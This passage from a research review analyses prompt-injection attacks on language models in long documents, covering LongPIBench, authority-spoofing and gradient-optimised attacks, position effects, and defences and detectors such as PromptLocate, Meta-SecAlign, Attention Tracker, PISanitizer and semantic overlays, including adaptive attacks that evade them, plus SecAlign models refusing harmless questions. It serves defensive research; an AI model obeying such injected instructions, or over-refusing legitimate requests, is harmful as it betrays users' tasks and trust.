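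General ability doesn't explain the range well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the models, the correlation between this score and attack success was weak and could easily be chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability. For example, developers can train models to rank instructions by source or to ignore instructions in data. But the competition compared finished models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

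In a more direct experiment from BIPIA, Yi and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B to ignore instructions in outside text, which they enclosed in special markers. With the best set of training answers, average attack success across all tasks fell from 12.4% to 0.5% for the 7B model and from 15.3% to 0.5% for the 13B model. The attacks came from categories that the training had not included, but they were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the trained model might do better. The averages cover all three injection positions, so these attacks can't have remained reliable at any of them.

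Position can have an effect of similar size in a model that remains vulnerable. In *Hidden in Memory*, moving the injection from the end of the document to a quarter of the way through raised the success rate from 3% to 61% for Kimi-K2.6, but only from 4% to 8% for GPT-5.5. An attacker who tested only the end would therefore have found the two models almost equally resistant.

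## The LongPIBench tests of injected instructions in long documents

Many tests of prompt injection hide the instruction in a text of at most a few hundred tokens, but a research paper or an email thread can run to tens of thousands. LongPIBench, which Liu, Jia and colleagues published in August 2026, tests injections in documents this long. Its four tasks are reviewing papers, screening résumés, summarising emails and reviewing code. Each task has 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones. The real papers are submissions that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected in 2024, the emails are from the energy company Enron, and the code changes are from GitHub.

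### Goals and attacks

The attacker has one of three goals in each job, and an attack succeeds if the model's output meets the condition:

| Job | First goal | Second goal | Third goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 | Only the writing criticised | No weaknesses listed |
| Résumé screening | Candidate qualified | Enough years of experience | Required degree |
| Email summary | Attacker's link in the summary | Draft reply agrees | Draft reply refuses |
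| Code review | Change approved | No comment marked "must fix" | No comments at all |

Models sometimes meet these conditions without an attack. GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the code changes when nobody had tampered with them, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without this baseline.

Five of the six handwritten attacks make the same plain request and differ only in what comes before it, which Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, call the separator. The naive attack has no separator. The others add a line break, a false report that the task is finished, a demand to disregard earlier instructions, or all of these combined. The sixth attack, authority spoofing, poses as a message from someone in charge. These are success rates in percent for the first goal in each job:

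| Model | Job | No attack | Naive | Combined | Authority spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Papers | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Résumés | 8 | 58 | 92 | 100 |
| | Emails | 0 | 91 | 90 | 97 |
| | Code | 26 | 75 | 79 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | Papers | 1 | 59 | 60 | 79 |
| | Résumés | 5 | 18 | 29 | 98 |
| | Emails | 0 | 0 | 2 | 68 |
| | Code | 27 | 30 | 41 | 86 |

The claim of authority may not be the only reason authority spoofing works so well. The paper-review version is about 130 words long, compared with 11 for the naive attack, and it also gives reasons to comply and repeats its demand. Testing an attack of the same length without the claim would show how much the claim contributes.

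The prompt layout may also have helped the attacker. GPT models received the task in the system message and the document in the user message, where instructions normally appear. However, authority spoofing still worked when Liu, Jia and colleagues moved the document to a tool's output.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Averaged over the four jobs, authority spoofing succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6, compared with 83% against the older GPT-4.1, with a baseline of 8% for both. Against the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, it succeeded 98% of the time, with a baseline of 10%.

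The study also tested GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. GCG succeeded on 81% of emails and 92% of code changes. Authority spoofing, a handwritten attack, reached 97% and 94% on undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the default model for the follow-up tests. Both reached 100% on papers and résumés. Liu, Jia and colleagues write that optimised attacks like GCG outperform handwritten ones, but their tables don't show this for authority spoofing.

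Authority spoofing succeeded every time on real papers, emails and code, but on only 42% of real résumés, compared with 100% of synthetic ones. Liu, Jia and colleagues describe the trends for real and synthetic documents as closely matching, but the résumé results do not match. Without an attack, the model passed 7% of the synthetic candidates and none of the real ones, so the real candidates may have been more obviously unsuitable.

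Success also depends on exactly what the attacker asks for. The naive attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded 97% of the time when the attacker asked for a code review with no comments. It never succeeded when the attacker asked for a review with no comment marked "must fix", although an empty review would have satisfied both requests.

### Front, middle and end

To test position, Liu, Jia and colleagues moved the injection between three parts of each document. The table gives success rates in percent, by default for Llama-3.1-8B:

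| Job | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 92 (introduction) | 100 (methodology) | 100 (conclusion) |
| Résumés | 100 (education) | 100 (work experience) | 100 (footnote) |
| Emails | 62 (first sentence) | 71 (attachment) | 70 (last sentence) |
| Code | 53 (first line) | 85 (middle of the code) | 87 (last line) |

With 100 documents, the 95% confidence interval for each figure extends up to 9.6 points either way. For code, the interval is 43 to 62% at the front and 79 to 92% at the end, so the gap is clearly real. The gap for papers is only 8 points, but it is probably real too, because all eight failures occurred at the same position, which would happen less than 1% of the time if position made no difference. The gap for emails is also 8 points, but chance could explain it because the intervals, 52 to 71% and 60 to 78%, overlap widely. Every attack in the résumé tests succeeded,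 so those results can't show an effect of position.

The conclusion of Liu, Jia and colleagues that later injections consistently do better therefore has firm support for code and weaker support for papers.

They suggest that earlier harmless instructions are less likely to override an injection that comes late. But the harmless instructions and the injection usually do not conflict. For example, a model can review a paper, as the user asked, and give it the rating the attacker asked for.

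Recency doesn't fit the figures well either. Results for the middle and the end differ by at most two points in every job. If closeness to the answer helped, an injection on the last line of code should do clearly better than one halfway through. The results look more like a disadvantage at the very front. In code, this could be because programmers often put licence notices and descriptions in the first lines of a file, so a model may have learned to give little weight to instructions there.

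The design can't rule this out, because the kind of text around the injection changes with its position. In emails, the middle position is inside an attachment, and the other two are in the message itself. In résumés, a footnote differs from the education section in more than its position. If the task instruction comes before the document, the end of the document is both nearest the answer and farthest from the instruction, so even a clear advantage there would have two possible explanations. The type of attack also matters. In the tests of defences, authority spoofing succeeded on 97% of emails with the same default model and no defence. No email figure in the position test is above 71%, so that test probably used a weaker attack or a different set-up.

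In a larger test on paper review, injections at the front were not weaker than those placed later. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) gave GPT-5-mini 1,441 real papers with the same injection in different places. The model rated 62.7% of them 8 out of 10 with the injection at the top of the first page, 59.2% with it in the middle and 61.1% with it at the top of the last page. The study describes this as a U shape with primacy, but the difference between the first and last pages is only 24 papers, which may well be chance. The injection was also weak, raising the average rating from 6.86 to 7.21, and many of these papers would have received an 8 without it. The front therefore has at most a slight advantage here, compared with a slight disadvantage in LongPIBench.

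### Defences that work on short texts

LongPIBench tests six defences that try to stop the model from following an injection. Three change only the prompt, by telling the model to ignore instructions in the document, by marking where the document begins and ends, or by repeating the task after it (the "sandwich" defence). SecInfer has the model generate several answers along different lines of reasoning. PromptLocate finds and removes the injected text after a detector called DataSentinel has flagged the document. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama that its developers trained to ignore injections, as *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes. The table gives the success of authority spoofing in percent on Llama-3.1-8B, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign:

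| Job | Documents | No defence | Sandwich | SecInfer | PromptLocate | Meta-SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Synthetic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| | Real | 100 | 100 | 99 | 87 | 99 |
| Résumés | Synthetic | 100 | 96 | 100 | 32 | 100 |
| | Real | 42 | 43 | 35 | 26 | 100 |
| Emails | Synthetic | 97 | 95 | 83 | 45 | 40 |
| | Real | 100 | 100 | 75 | 23 | 42 |
| Code | Synthetic | 94 | 92 | 79 | 47 | 71 |
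| | Real | 100 | 100 | 95 | 31 | 100 |

The two other prompt-based defences did about as badly as the sandwich defence. PromptLocate helped most, though usually not enough to rely on. DataSentinel detected every attack on synthetic papers, so the 56% that still succeeded did so because PromptLocate left too much of the injected text in place.

In Liu, Jia and colleagues' table, attacks on résumés succeeded 100% of the time with and without Meta-SecAlign, although their text says the defense substantially reduced them. On real résumés, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the defended model and 42% of the time against the undefended one. Liu, Jia and colleagues warn that these results may not apply to the stronger 70-billion-parameter version.

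To find out whether length was to blame, they kept the attack and the model fixed and changed only how much of a paper the model received. These are the success rates in percent:

| Text supplied | No defence | Sandwich | SecInfer | PromptLocate | Meta-SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92 | 90 | 92 | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract and two sections | 93 | 93 | 93 | 19 | 2 |
| Full paper | 98 | 96 | 91 | 45 | 78 |

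Meta-SecAlign blocked every attack in an abstract but only about a fifth of those in a full paper. The attack success rate rises sharply once the text extends beyond the first two sections, so a test on moderately longer texts would have missed the increase.

However, the last row, labelled "full paper", seems to contain results from four tasks. All seven of its figures, including the two columns left out here, match the previous test's averages over papers, résumés, emails and code to the nearest point. The figures for paper reviews alone in that test were 100% for Meta-SecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate. The rise from 2% to 78% would therefore reflect a change of task as well as length. If both tests used the same attack, the conclusion probably still holds, because the figures for papers alone would make the rise steeper.

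The same row appears in a comparison with three benchmarks that use shorter texts, including AgentDojo. Attacks against SecInfer, PromptLocate and Meta-SecAlign succeeded at most 1% of the time on all three, but 91%, 45% and 78% of the time, respectively, on LongPIBench. Liu, Jia and colleagues say that every benchmark in the comparison used the combined attack, but the LongPIBench row matches the averages for authority spoofing, so part of the difference may come from a stronger attack on LongPIBench. Their text also gives PromptLocate's figure as 74% and says that most of the others reached 100%, but the table lists 45% for PromptLocate and nothing above 98%.

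### Detectors

A detector can fail by flagging clean documents or by missing attacks. The table shows both kinds of error on the synthetic documents, with the percentage of false alarms first and the percentage of missed attacks second:

| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43 / 3 | 35 / 0 | 43 / 21 | 23 / 19 |
| DataSentinel | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 77 / 14 | 54 / 0 |
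| PIShield | 0 / 34 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 85 | 0 / 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 4 / 62 | 0 / 42 | 1 / 98 | 0 / 37 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 73 / 5 |

PIShield looks fairly good on code, where it caught 87% of attacks with no false alarms and still caught 82% in real code changes. In the other three tasks, it missed 42 to 74% of attacks on real documents. Attention Tracker, which checks the model's attention weights for signs of an attack, missed half of the attacks on real emails and wrongly flagged 31% of the clean ones. Of the other four detectors, two flagged every document and two flagged none.

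Liu, Jia and colleagues tested splitting a document into pieces of different sizes and flagging the whole document when a detector finds any piece suspicious. Small pieces led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms, and larger pieces had the opposite effect. False alarms increase with smaller pieces because each document has more pieces that could be wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 64% of clean documents that have twenty pieces.

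### Dilution or position

Liu, Jia and colleagues propose two explanations for the effect of length, and both could be true. One is dilution: as the input grows, whatever signal a defence relies on makes up less of it. The other is that position changes the relative influence of the trusted and injected instructions.

Geng, Wang and colleagues had already argued that defences fail in long contexts because the injection makes up so little of the text. For example, a hypothetical 50-token injection is 10% of a 500-token prompt but less than 1% of an 8,000-token one. Yet undefended Llama followed the injection 92% of the time in an abstract and at least as often in a full paper, so dilution must weaken the defence much more than it weakens the attack. For agents without such a defence, *Where You Inject Matters* found only a weak tendency for injections to succeed less often in longer code files,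 and chance could explain it.

Recency can't explain why attacks work better in longer contexts, because extra text never brings an injection closer to the answer. Extra text can, however, separate the injection from the trusted instruction, and *Constitutional adapters* (2026) attributes the failure of system messages as defences to this distance. In short contexts, a protective system message worked about as well as changing the model's internal vectors at every token. In long contexts, the model resisted attacks less well with the message than without it, while the best of the other methods still worked. This fits the distance explanation, but dilution would predict much the same result, because the added text also made the system message a smaller part of the prompt.

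The sandwich defence, which puts the reminder right after the document, failed on both full papers and abstracts, so its failure provides little evidence about the effects of distance or length.

Meta-SecAlign may have failed for a different reason, related to its training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, showed that an earlier version, SecAlign, taught models to reject text merely because it came late in the prompt. They gave models two harmless questions in one prompt. On general knowledge questions, Llama-3 with SecAlign refused 3.5% of the first questions and 34% of the second. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Mistral with SecAlign refused about 1% and 90%.

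The recipe in *Meta-SecAlign* places the training injections at random positions, which should discourage this shortcut. But if the training texts were short, random positions within them would not prepare the model for an injection thousands of tokens into a document. Meta-SecAlign could then fail on long papers because it was trained on short texts, even if dilution and distance were not problems in themselves.

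To separate dilution from distance, an experimenter could vary the amount of text before the injection and after it. Suppose the trusted instruction comes first and the defence works on short prompts. The surrounding text should be of one kind throughout, so that moving the injection doesn't also move it into a different kind of section. The two explanations then predict different attack success:

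| Tokens before injection | Tokens after injection | If dilution is the cause | If distance from the trusted instruction is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | Low | Low |
| 250 | 7,750 | High | Low |
| 7,750 | 250 | High | High |

The prompts in the last two rows have the same length, so the injection is equally diluted in both, but it is far from the trusted instruction only in the last row. The middle prompt also puts the injection far from the answer, which might weaken the attack for reasons unrelated to the defence. Running all three prompts on an undefended model would measure that effect. *MINE* (2026) shows one way to prepare such texts, with 694 question-answering passages in matched short and long versions.

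A further test could keep the long prompt but block attention to the added text, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did when they tested which passages a model uses. The injection would stay at the same distance from the trusted instruction, but there would be almost no other text to dilute attention. If the defence started working again, dilution would be a likelier cause of its earlier failure than distance. Liu, Jia and colleagues recommend analysing attention or internal vectors to tell the explanations apart, but without an intervention like this, attention weights would show only which text the model attends to. The experiment would also need more documents than LongPIBench has. For success rates near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference four times out of five takes about 400 documents in each condition.

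## Defences that use attention or position

A defender with access to a model's internals can check its attention weights for signs of an injected instruction. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that raises an alarm when certain attention heads attend less to the trusted instruction.

### Attention Tracker

To find those heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences. The trusted instruction told the model to say a random word, and each sentence appeared once on its own and once with a crude injection added at the end. For every head, they summed the attention that the last token of the prompt gave to the trusted instruction. With $\mu$ for the mean of this sum and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, they kept a head if

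$$\mu_{\text{clean}}-4\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{attack}}+4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

For example, suppose a head has a mean of 0.50 on clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and a mean of 0.10 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.03. It qualifies because four standard deviations below the clean mean is 0.34, which is higher than 0.22, four standard deviations above the attacked mean. Few heads qualify. In Llama-3-8B, only 0.3% did, or about three of its 1,024.

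The focus score of a new prompt is the average attention that the chosen heads give to the trusted instruction. If the score falls below a threshold, the detector rejects the prompt. The check needs no extra run of the model.

Hung and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random attacked prompt than to a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On two collections of mostly short prompts, Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 with all five models they tested. Using every attention head of Llama-3-8B instead of only the selected ones lowered Attention Tracker's score on one collection from 0.99 to 0.82. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a defender still has to find a threshold that works on new documents.

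Hung and colleagues also compared several styles of attack and found that the more successful styles left less attention on the trusted instruction. This is only a correlation, though they treat the shift in attention as an explanation of why models obey injections. They varied the wording of the attack, not the attention itself, and forceful wording could separately attract attention and make the model obey. Their method for choosing heads may also have picked ones that simply respond to a late instruction, whether or not the model obeys it, because the attacked sentences always had a second instruction at the end and the clean ones had none. Li, Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that attention affects obedience. They directly increased attention to a system message and found that the model followed it more closely.

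### Attention Tracker on agents and long documents

The detector works much less well on agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it with the same five models on emails and on the results of tool calls. They also built a variant, AttnDA, which uses all the heads and weights each by how well it separates attacked prompts from clean ones. The table gives the average AUROC:

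| Test data | Attention Tracker, original heads | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker performed close to chance even after Kawasaki and Lee chose new heads for it, possibly because attacks do not shift attention in the same direction in every head. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads gave the trusted instruction a larger share of attention when an attack was present. Attention Tracker discards such heads, while AttnDA can use them. If so many heads give more attention to the trusted instruction during an attack, a loss of attention to it cannot be a general sign of injection. But Kawasaki and Lee had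 only 51 AgentDojo samples, and for about a quarter of the heads, the direction of the shift changed too often between random resamples of the data to be reliable.

They also point out that the published code calculates the focus score differently from the original paper. The paper uses the attention on the trusted instruction, while the code divides this by the total attention on the instruction and the data. An attention sink can therefore change the paper's score without changing the code's. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the start marker, 0.3 to the instruction and 0.1 to the data. The paper's score is 0.3 and the code's is 0.75. If the start marker's share rises to 0.8 and the other two halve, the paper's score drops to 0.15, as it might in an attack, but the code's stays at 0.75.

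When Geng and colleagues ran Attention Tracker on six sets of documents, mostly between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens long, it flagged every document, clean or attacked. This is probably because a long document draws attention away from the instruction even when it contains no injection. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data lowered the score only slightly, but even a slight drop may cross a threshold suited to short prompts.

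### Where a model commits to an injection

A detector that responds to the presence of an injection may not measure whether the model obeys it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service assistant and sent it 300 user messages, some of which tried to talk it out of that role. When the model complied, they reran the prompt and replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the average vector from runs in which it had resisted, to see whether it would now resist.

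At every layer, a simple classifier could recognise an attack from the vectors with at least 80% accuracy. Replacing the vector had little effect before layer 19 of 36, but reversed compliance in about 90% of cases at layer 24. In the other models tested, the effect also peaked in roughly the last third of the network. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect. On prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, the resistant average raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%, while a random vector lowered it to 15%.

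The model may start processing the injection well before the late peak. Wen and colleagues changed only the last token, so when they did this in an early layer, later layers could still collect information about the injection from the other tokens. They describe layer 24 as a point where intervention works, not as the place where the model first computes its decision. Replacing only that layer's attention output reversed 21% of cases, while replacing the whole vector reversed 90.5%, because most of the relevant information had already arrived from earlier layers. Attention must have carried it to the last token at some point, but no single layer's attention decides the outcome. Most of the heads that Attention Tracker uses are in the first or middle layers, so it may be detecting an attack well before the model's response to it has settled.

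The results are weaker for the attacks most relevant to this report. When injections were inside retrieved text, the resistant average reversed at most 43% of cases, and a random vector did equally well. In a smaller pilot of 44 cases, an average taken from direct attacks reversed 95.5%, so the late layers may matter for these injections too. Changing one token had much less effect on agents and models that reason at length, perhaps because they choose an action over many tokens.

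A detector that used the vectors at layer 24 reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at layer 1. When an attacker optimised the text against this detector, its detection rate fell from 100% to 48%, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

### Removing the suspect text

PISanitizer uses attention to find the injection and remove it. Geng and colleagues give the document to a separate small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and instruct it to do whatever the document tells it to. The model generates one token, and they measure how much attention that token gives to each part of the document. An injected instruction should get more attention than text that answers the user's question, because the model has been told to follow instructions and has not been given the question.

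For each token in the document, the method averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer and takes the highest layer average. It smooths these values along the text, finds the peaks and merges nearby ones into groups, because an instruction usually occupies several neighbouring tokens. If the strongest group exceeds a threshold, the method deletes it and starts again, up to five times. The cleaned document then goes to the model that performs the task.

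Geng and colleagues inserted injections at random places in 100 documents for each of six tasks. The table shows the results for the combined attack when Llama-3.1-8B also performed the tasks. Success rates are in percent, and quality is a score from 0 to 1 whose definition varies by task.

| Task | Success, no defence | Success, sandwich | Success, PISanitizer | Quality, no attack | Quality, attack and PISanitizer |
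|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paper | 92 | 77 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Questions across documents | 66 | 46 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Report summaries | 97 | 98 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| News summaries | 91 | 98 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Code completion | 73 | 68 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Finding a passage | 27 | 42 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When a document contained an injection, the method deleted about 90% of the injected tokens, and about 80% of the tokens it deleted belonged to the injection. On clean documents, it deleted less than one token on average. When Geng and colleagues replaced the separate instruction to obey with the user's own question, quality on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42 for multi-document questions, because the method deleted text that the answer needed.

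They argue that attackers face a trade-off, because an instruction that a model is more likely to follow also attracts more attention and is easier to find. Six attacks designed to get round the method succeeded at most 4% of the time, compared with 35 to 82% without it. The argument is weaker when the two models differ, because an instruction might work on the working model without attracting much attention in the small one. The method could also have trouble with a manual or an email full of legitimate requests, because it looks for text that reads as an order, whether or not it is malicious. The results also don't show that attention causes obedience, since deleting an instruction stops a model from following it no matter how the instruction was found.

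*MINE* describes a filter that does not use attention or look for instructions at all. It splits the retrieved text into short spans, turns each span and the user's question into vectors, and keeps the spans that best fit the question and one another. If $s$ is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the chosen spans, and $V$ is how widely those spans are scattered, the filter looks for a high value of

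$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-s^2)-0.4\,V$$

An injection about an unrelated subject scores badly on both terms. The filter also puts the most relevant span first, because models use information in the middle of a prompt less reliably.

The tests used the 694 matched pairs of short and long passages. GPT-5.4-mini made the long versions, which average 4,032 words, by expanding the text before and after the sentence with the answer. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B in percent, with the short version first. Results for ordinary attacks are averaged over five styles, and the adaptive attacker knew exactly how the filter worked.

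| Defence | Accuracy, ordinary attacks | Success, ordinary attacks | Success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 / 29.9 | 70.5 / 75.5 | 90.2 / 98.9 |
| Sandwich | 68.2 / 69.9 | 29.4 / 25.5 | 16.3 / 39.8 |
| MINE | 91.9 / 89.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 4.8 / 23.2 |

Length hardly affected the filter except under an adaptive attack, which planted two injections, both on the subject of the document, at opposite ends of the text. The filter keeps 5 spans of a short passage and 40 of a long one, so a relevant-looking injection has more chances to be kept in a long text, which may explain the rise to 23.2%. Accuracy under this attack also fell from 85% to 65%. The approach suits specific questions best, because a request to summarise a whole document gives the filter little to match. The tests did not include such a request.

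### Putting the trusted instruction last

If a model favours the latest instruction, the developer can put the trusted one after the untrusted text or repeat it there. Moving the user's question below the search results made most models more resistant in the early test by Li, Peng and colleagues. Repeating the instruction, known as the sandwich defence, has had mixed results. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, it reduced attack success by 15 to 20 points on questions but did not reduce it on summaries. It also lowered the quality of code completion on clean documents from 0.42 to 0.34. On *LongPIBench*, it stopped almost none of the attacks. It did better with agents in the tests for *MINE*, where attack success on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 96.5% to 12%. However, the share of replies in the correct format also fell, from 99% to 78%.

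The paired passages suggest that placement matters in long texts. A reminder not to follow instructions in the passage, placed before it, let through 43% of ordinary attacks on Llama-3.1-70B in short passages and 81% in long ones. The sandwich defence, which repeats the task directly after the passage, got slightly better with length against the same attacks. A longer passage moves the reminder further from the end of the prompt, but not the repeated task. If the defences had weakened only because they made up less of the prompt, both should have got worse. However, the two defences also use different wording, and the sandwich defence did get worse with length against the adaptive attack.

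Repeating the task makes the model more likely to do it, but does not instruct the model to do only that task. With the sandwich defence and the simplest attack on short passages, Llama-3.2-3B answered the user's question in 74% of cases and carried out the injection in 60%. The two figures add up to 134%, so at least 34% of its replies did both. The repeated instruction and the injection are both ordinary text, and putting the instruction last does not show that it comes from someone with more authority.

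The sandwich defence puts one copy of the trusted instruction before the document and another after it, so an instruction that an attacker hides in the document is neither first nor last. Such attacks often succeed anyway, so their success can't depend entirely on coming first or last.

### Marking which tokens are data

The software that assembles a prompt can usually identify which text came from a web page or a tool, but it normally passes this information to the model only as more text. Spotlighting, for example, adds visible marks to untrusted text. Segment embeddings instead add a learned vector to each token's vector to indicate the token's source. An attacker can imitate written marks but can't set the source vector by writing text. The model has to learn what these vectors mean, and ISE, a defence that uses segment embeddings, changes the model's own weights to teach it.

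*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) leaves the weights of Qwen3.5-9B unchanged and attaches small trained networks to every layer except the first. When the software marks a passage as untrusted, these networks adjust only the vectors of the tokens in that passage. The training data were passages with planted instructions, and the target was the answer the unmodified model gave without them. This trained the networks to make the model use a marked passage as information without following instructions in it.

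One of his benchmarks, SEP, puts a harmless extra instruction either in the data, where the model should ignore it, or in the trusted part, where the model should follow it. Separation is the percentage of instructions the model ignores in the data, out of those it follows in the trusted part. A model that ignored extra instructions everywhere would look safe by this measure, so the utility column gives the percentage of extra instructions each model follows in the trusted part. The last two columns show attack success on other benchmarks.

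| Defence | SEP separation | SEP utility | TensorTrust attacks | AlpacaFarm attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 92.5 | 35.3 | 99.0 |
| Sandwich | 40.0 | 93.2 | 25.8 | 97.1 |
| Spotlighting | 47.9 | 93.6 | 34.5 | 84.1 |
| Special tokens, with fine-tuning | 98.1 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| One learned vector per layer | 98.4 | 92.9 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
| Semantic overlay | 98.8 | 93.1 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

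Fine-tuning on the same examples gave similar separation, but the fine-tuned model also ignored many legitimate instructions. A fixed vector in each layer, added only to the marked tokens, did nearly as well as the overlay on three of the four measures. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from marking the right tokens inside the network, and less from how they are marked. The model could still read the marked text and quoted all 500 test passages back without error.

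On AgentDojo, the overlay reduced attack success from 12.8% to zero. When another model rewrote the injections to get past the overlay, 10.8% succeeded, compared with 97% on the unprotected model. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items, and on 14% after Penman trained the overlay against such attacks. Attackers cannot remove the mark by writing text, but they can write text that weakens its effect. The mark also depends on the software identifying the text's source correctly. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the software may treat it as the user's own words.

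### If position made no difference

A model with no positional bias would still have to decide whose instructions to follow. Moving the trusted instruction to the end would achieve nothing, and repeating it would help only as a reminder. *MINE* would no longer need to put the most relevant span first, but its filter would still remove text unrelated to the question. PISanitizer would still be useful because it looks for instructions wherever they are. Token marking and training on the rank of different sources would matter most, since they directly address whose instructions the model should follow.

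Limits on what an agent can do would matter just as much. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system in 2025, CaMeL, that works out the permitted steps from the user's request and enforces security rules on them. Even if the model follows an injected instruction, the instruction may fail to trigger a harmful action. Geng and colleagues object that such rules are hard to write and do not suit tasks like summarising a document, where the harm is in the text the model produces.
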